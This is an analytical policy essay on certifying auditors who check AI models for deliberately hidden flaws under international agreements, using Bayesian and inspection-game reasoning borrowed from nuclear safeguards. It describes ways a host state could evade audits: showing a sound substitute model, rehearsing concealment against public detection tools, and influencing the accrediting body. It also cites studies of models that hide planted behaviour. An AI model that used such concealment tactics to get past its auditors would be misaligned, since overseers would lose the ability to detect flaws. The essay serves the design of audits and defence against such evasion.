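Nuclear inspectors multiply chances in a similar way. In the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, the probability of detection combines the probability of selecting a falsified item with the probability of identifying it as falsified. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and a state would have to tamper with at least five to divert enough material for a bomb. Inspectors must check 37 containers, by the agency's formula, to have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of the five. If their instrument identifies a falsified container only 40% of the time, their chance of detection is about 55%. According to the glossary, the detection probability achieved may fall short of the planned level for this reason.

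### Two numbers that no cooperative test measures

The auditor's certified skill has little effect on the result. Raising the certified detection rate from 90% to 99% would lower the probability of a hidden flaw after a clean report only from 16.7% to 16.3%. Changes in the carry-over and in the chance of seeing the right model matter much more, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Carry-over | Relevant model certain | Chance of relevant model 0.6 | Chance of relevant model 0.3 |
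|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| 0.4 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| 0.1 | 19.3% | 19.6% | 19.8% |

If the state shows the same substitute model at every audit, no number of clean reports can lower the probability below 9%, because the substitute has no flaws to find. A single audit by a perfect auditor would also leave it at 9%.

A cooperative test cannot supply either number, because its builders do not seriously try to hide the flaw and they give the auditor the flawed model. Other evidence gives only rough guidance. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some test models readily confessed their hidden behaviour, which would be unrealistic for more capable models, since those might hide it competently. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a detection rate from their two games.

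For the chance of seeing the relevant model, nuclear safeguards offer a precedent that is not very encouraging. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, say that analysts can quantify detection inside declared facilities, where inspectors who take every available measure miss about 10% of violations. They call the same task for undeclared facilities unsolved. They suggest four ways to attempt it:

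- **By analogy.** Assume that a full effort also misses 10% in undeclared facilities, and that half the effort detects half as much. Nobody could check the assumption.
- **By Bayes' theorem**, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which the worked example uses. Experts list the signs that a secret plant would leave and estimate how often each would appear.
- **By counting past cases.** Divide the undetected violations by all known violations. There are few cases, and nobody can count the violations that remain secret.
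- **By following the process.** Estimate the errors at each stage of intelligence work, from planning to reporting, and combine them. If each of five stages loses 10% of the violations that reach it, the whole process misses 41%.

The last method seems the most useful for AI. A government could separately estimate the chances that the host declared the flawed model, that the auditors received the same version and that nobody altered the readings, then multiply them. The result would still depend on judgement, but officials could see which step they doubted most.

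The 20% starting figure is also a judgement, and governments will disagree about it. Listner and colleagues note that a method that treats states equally would have to assume the same prior probability for each, although this hardly reflects reality. An international body would have the same difficulty, but it could publish only the rates and let each government use its own prior. In the corrected example, a clean report multiplies the odds of a hidden flaw by 0.80 and an alarm multiplies them by 4.7. A trusting government that began at 5% would go to 4% after a clean report and 20% after an alarm. A suspicious one that began at 50% would go to 45% or 83%, so the same alarm could lead the first government to ask questions and the second to demand sanctions.

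### Whether the audit deters cheating

An audit that gives a rival government little information can still deter cheating, because the audited state has to consider the chance of an alarm before it hides anything. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, treats this as a game between an inspector and a state. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began to commission this kind of analysis in the early 1960s.

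Let *B* be the state's gain from cheating that goes undetected, *C* the cost to it of any alarm, *f* the false-alarm rate and *a* the chance that a concealing state sets off an alarm. A state that cheats can expect (1 − *a*)*B* − *aC*. An honest state can expect −*fC*, because auditors sometimes accuse it by mistake. Honesty is the better choice when

*a* > (*B* + *fC*) / (*B* + *C*).

If the state would lose five times as much from an alarm as it would gain by cheating, the right-hand side is (1 + 0.25)/6 = 20.8%, so the example's 23.6% chance of an alarm is enough to deter it. If the carry-over were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the chance of an alarm would be 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 18.2%, and the state would do better to cheat. Whether the audit deters cheating therefore depends on a small difference in the carry-over, which nobody has measured. A government that was sure the audit deterred the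 state should also have begun with less than 20% suspicion.

The formula assumes that a false alarm hurts an honest state as much as a true one hurts a cheat. Avenhaus allows the harm from a false alarm to be smaller. If governments could clear an honest state quickly, so that it lost only *B* from a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 17.5%, and even the weaker audit would deter cheating. But this works only if the follow-up exposes cheats. Some alarms will concern a sound model that a cheat has substituted for the right one. If investigators cleared that model without checking for a substitution, cheating would again be slightly worthwhile.

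Other changes weaken deterrence. The formula assumes that a state caught cheating gains nothing, but a state might use a flawed model for a year before the audit. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet an agreement's objectives. If the state had already obtained the whole benefit by the time it was caught, the threshold would rise to 25%, and 23.6% would no longer be enough.

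Governments may also hesitate to punish. An alarm that leaves them 54% sure is a poor reason to impose the full penalty, and Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties when findings are ambiguous. Their suggestion is meant for a state that spreads a violation over several ambiguous incidents, where partial penalties are better than none. But if the state expected only half the penalty, the threshold in the example would be 32%. The low carry-over therefore weakens deterrence in two ways, by making alarms rarer and by making each one less convincing.

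### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Auditors who raise alarms on weaker evidence catch more cheats but also accuse more honest states. For the next table, we assume that auditors give each model a suspicion score, and that the scores of sound and flawed models each follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example of baggage inspectors. We set the carry-over to 0.4 at a false-alarm rate of 5% and keep the chance of seeing the relevant model at 0.6.

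| False-alarm rate | Detection of the concealed flaw | Alarm chance for a concealing state | Alarm chance needed to deter | Probability of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 9.4% | 17.5% | 70% |
| 5% | 36% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 54% |
| 10% | 50% | 34.1% | 25.0% | 46% |

Auditors with the lowest false-alarm rates make the most believable accusations, but they accuse too few cheats to deter cheating. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability at a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate. A government that cared mainly about deterrence might prefer 5% or 10%. If the carry-over were 0.3, auditors could restore deterrence by accepting a false-alarm rate slightly above 7%, but about one in 14 audits of an honest state would then end in an accusation.

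Avenhaus also shows why a government has to commit itself to auditing. If the host always complied, audits would produce only false alarms, so the rival would be tempted to stop them, and the host would then be tempted to cheat. Constant compliance is therefore not a stable outcome. But if the rival credibly announces beforehand that it will always inspect and how readily it will raise an alarm, the host does best to comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar result for a series of inspections, where the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. A host that knows the year's last audit is over has no further reason to comply, so an agreement should not let the host know when the audits have run out.

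### Whether the host knows its own chances better

The rival government estimates a 23.6% chance of an alarm, but the host knows which model it will show and may be able to lower that chance. The chance is 36% if it shows the flawed model and 5% if it shows a sound substitute. A state that could substitute freely would show the substitute and face the same 5% risk as an honest state. No penalty, however large, would deter it, because cheating would not make an alarm more likely.

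The 23.6% figure is right for deterrence only if the host cannot control which model the auditors examine. That would be roughly true if auditors chose at random among the host's models and could match their choice to the one in use. If the 0.6 only reflects the rival's ignorance of what the host will do, averaging over it overstates how well the audit deters.

The host also knows how it hid the flaw. It can rehearse the audit with published tools, such as the ones Sheshadri and colleagues released, and improve its concealment until those tools find nothing. But it has no access to tools the auditors have kept private, and it doesn't know which of its engineers might talk. The rival government knows more about both, especially if it has informants. Neither side can be certain how likely the audit is to find the flaw.

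Deterrence depends on how likely the host thinks it is to be caught. Iran altered the workshop at Kalaye Electric before it let inspectors take samples, and presumably expected the samples to reveal less than they did. A host that believed the chance of an alarm was 10% when it was really 23.6% would cheat, and auditors would catch it about a quarter of the time. The rival could correct the host's estimate by publishing a certificate with a good score against concealment, without describing every method.

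### What a certificate still gives

Certification sets a minimum level of skill. In the example, an uncertified auditor that finds only 30% of planted flaws would have a 9.2% chance of raising an alarm at a concealing state, if its skill carried over to the same degree. That would not deter the host from cheating, and a clean report would lower the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 19.3%. The certified auditor's 23.6% chance is low, but it is two and a half times as high, which could be enough to deter the host.

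The certificate's other main benefit is that it can make accusations more credible. A government whose model has failed an audit will say that the auditors are biased or that they find fault with everything. A low measured false-alarm rate is a good answer to the second complaint. If the auditors wrongly flag 5% of sound models, an alarm in the example raises the probability of a flaw to 54%. If they wrongly flag 30%, the probability rises only to 22%, which is too weak to be worth announcing.

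An accrediting body has to test an auditor on many sound models to show that its false-alarm rate is low. The auditor would need to clear 59 in a row before the body could be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. The rate may also rise in the field, much as it did in Taylor and colleagues' main game, where the opposing team had given some sound models odd habits. An honest host would have no reason to do that, but its models may be odd for other reasons, so the body should include unusual sound models in the test.

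A shared test gives both governments a common method and vocabulary. They can argue about whether the auditors followed an agreed procedure, and the host's own experts can repeat the steps that led to an alarm. UK AISI describes guidance from the international network of AI institutes that covers logs and scoring criteria, which would help with this. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of qualified experts to deal promptly with ambiguities. Such a commission would work faster if its members already accepted the same tests.

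Governments that share test methods may still disagree about what a result means. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying AI with verifying the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and trained experts on either side could check the measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement, and that methods for reading a model's internal activity do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

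It is fair to object to expecting too much from an alarm based on internal readings. The objection is weaker when the auditors can reproduce the harmful behaviour on demand, because anyone with access to the model can then watch it happen. A certificate could give more credit to detections that another team has repeated.

### How a certificate can mislead

The most likely mistake is to read "detects 90% of flaws" as a 90% chance of catching this state. Officials may also conclude that a clean report leaves a 10% chance of a flaw. That is wrong even if the certified rate holds in the field, because the remaining chance depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the audit. If the rate does hold, the remaining chance is 2.6% in the example, and 9.5% for a government that initially put the chance of a flaw at 50%.

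These errors can change decisions. According to UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. Suppose the rival government would relax its own restrictions if the probability of a hidden flaw were below 10%. A clean report taken at face value would persuade it to relax them, but the same report would not after both corrections. Only an alarm would then affect its policy, and it could reasonably ask whether the audit was worth giving access to its own models in exchange.

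A host could also use the certificate to avoid scrutiny. It could invite a highly rated auditor to examine a sound model, publish the clean report, and refuse further questions by saying that a certified expert had already answered them. If the host picks the auditor, it can choose the certified one whose methods it understands best.

Figures that experts offer cautiously can also become official. In 1977, an advisory group recommended numerical goals to the IAEA for detection probability, false alarms and other matters. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such. The numbers later entered the agency's glossary. Similarly, diplomats could come to quote a certificate's 90% score on one set of planted flaws as the auditor's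 detection rate.

Commercial certificates are even less suited to this purpose. In May 2026, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced an accreditation programme for AI testing firms, which the not-for-profit AI Verify Foundation will run. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) says the scheme will benefit companies that want outsiders to find weaknesses in their products before release. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST, which accredits cybersecurity firms, followed in August with a standard for providers that test AI systems. In both cases, buyers need to identify competent testers and generally want them to find flaws. Such accreditation may be good evidence of skill, but a rival government cannot infer from it how a firm would do against a client that wanted it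 to fail.

### Distrust of the accrediting body

Both governments would probably accept a certificate only from a body in which both take part, so the host would have a say in how the body tests the auditors who later inspect the host. It might learn which flaws they miss, and it might influence the test. The auditor described earlier found 15 of 15 easy flaws and 1 of 5 hard ones, and so scored 80%. If the host's delegates persuaded the body to drop the hard flaws as unrealistic, the score would rise to 100%, but the auditor's chance of finding a hard flaw would still be 20%. The delegates could make reasonable arguments for the change, and some of those arguments might be right.

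The host might also press for a low pass mark, vote against withdrawing a certificate, or seek certification for auditors it controls. The Moscow laboratory was accredited while a ministry told its staff which results to report.

Excluding the inspected state from certification would make any accusation easier to reject. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the international network of AI institutes, so if the network certified auditors, China could object that its rivals had graded their own inspectors.

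Some safeguards from private auditing would help. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and disclosure of auditors' financial relationships. An international body could apply similar rules to people who have worked for the governments concerned. It could also let each government contribute planted flaws that the others do not see before the test. Each government could then give the auditors' results on its own flaws more weight than their overall score.

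A government that still distrusted the certifying body could use auditors it had tested in private, but the host would have to admit them, and other governments would have no reason to accept their findings. Fujimoto and Benz want multi-party verification for military AI, whereas current commitments rely on self-verification. A reasonable compromise would be a team of certified auditors from several countries and the rival's own specialists.

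National intelligence can add evidence that the host does not control. Suppose an intelligence service would detect signs of a concealment programme 30% of the time if one existed, and would mistakenly see such signs 5% of the time if none did. If the audit and the service both found nothing, the probability of a hidden flaw in the example would fall to 13%, compared with 16.7% after the clean report alone. If both raised an alarm, the probability would be 88%. These figures assume that the audit's errors are independent of the service's, which would not be true if the auditors got their suspicions from a briefing by the same service.

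Baker and colleagues observe that governments may be able to gather intelligence without the other side's agreement, but that third parties have more difficulty verifying it. A certified audit needs that agreement but is easier for third parties to verify, so a government might decide privately on the basis of intelligence and use the audit to persuade its allies. It might also use intelligence to choose the site and model, which would raise the 0.6 in the example. Raising that figure to 0.9 and the carry-over to 0.8 would roughly halve the probability after a clean report, to 8.4%.

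### What a certificate should state

A certificate should state its assumptions and conditions of validity, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. The entries below come from an invented certificate whose results roughly match the example:

| Entry | Invented example | How a rival government would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who passed | A named team of six, with one version of an AI agent and a listed set of tools | To check that the same team and agent carry out the audit |
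| Flaws planted | 120 flaws of four kinds; a second team confirmed that each one worked | To see which kinds of flaw the test left out |
| Result without concealment | Found 54 of 60 | As the certified detection rate, 90% |
| Result with concealment | Found 22 of 60 that ten people had spent six months hiding | To estimate the carry-over, about 0.41 against a team of that size |
| False alarms | Flagged 6 of 120 sound models, including some with harmless oddities | To judge how much an alarm is worth |
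| Test conditions | Four weeks per model, white-box access, the auditors' own computers, no hints | To compare with the terms the host offers |
| Matters not tested | Whether the host shows the relevant model, declares every model and keeps honest records | To identify what other evidence has to cover |
| Control of the test | Which governments chose the flaws, set the pass mark and paid, and who dissented | To decide how far to believe the scores |
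| Validity | Expires after 12 months, or earlier if the agent changes or a new method of concealment defeats it | To reject an outdated score |
| Withheld information | Descriptions of individual flaws and the results for each type | To know what to ask for in confidence |

The body should print counts beside the percentages so that readers can work out how uncertain each rate is. It should also describe its aims and methods openly but withhold sensitive details. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar approach in a paper, favouring maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding dangerous material and details that could contaminate later tests.

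Each audit needs a separate report on what no certificate can settle in advance. It should identify the model examined, explain how the auditors matched it to the one in use, list the requests the host refused, and state how much the conditions differed from those in the certification test. A government can use the certificate to judge how well the auditor's test performance carries over to a state that hides flaws, but it has to use this report and its own intelligence to estimate the chance that the auditors saw the relevant model.

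Even a certificate this detailed might not settle whether an audit deters. A score of 22 out of 60 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 26% to 49%. With a 0.6 chance of seeing the relevant model, the chance of an alarm would be between 17% and 32%, a range that includes the 20.8% threshold. If auditors found 220 of 600 concealed flaws, the chance of an alarm would be between 22% and 26%, above the threshold. An AI agent could perhaps take a test that long, but somebody would have to hide the 600 flaws, and the 0.6 chance would still be an estimate.
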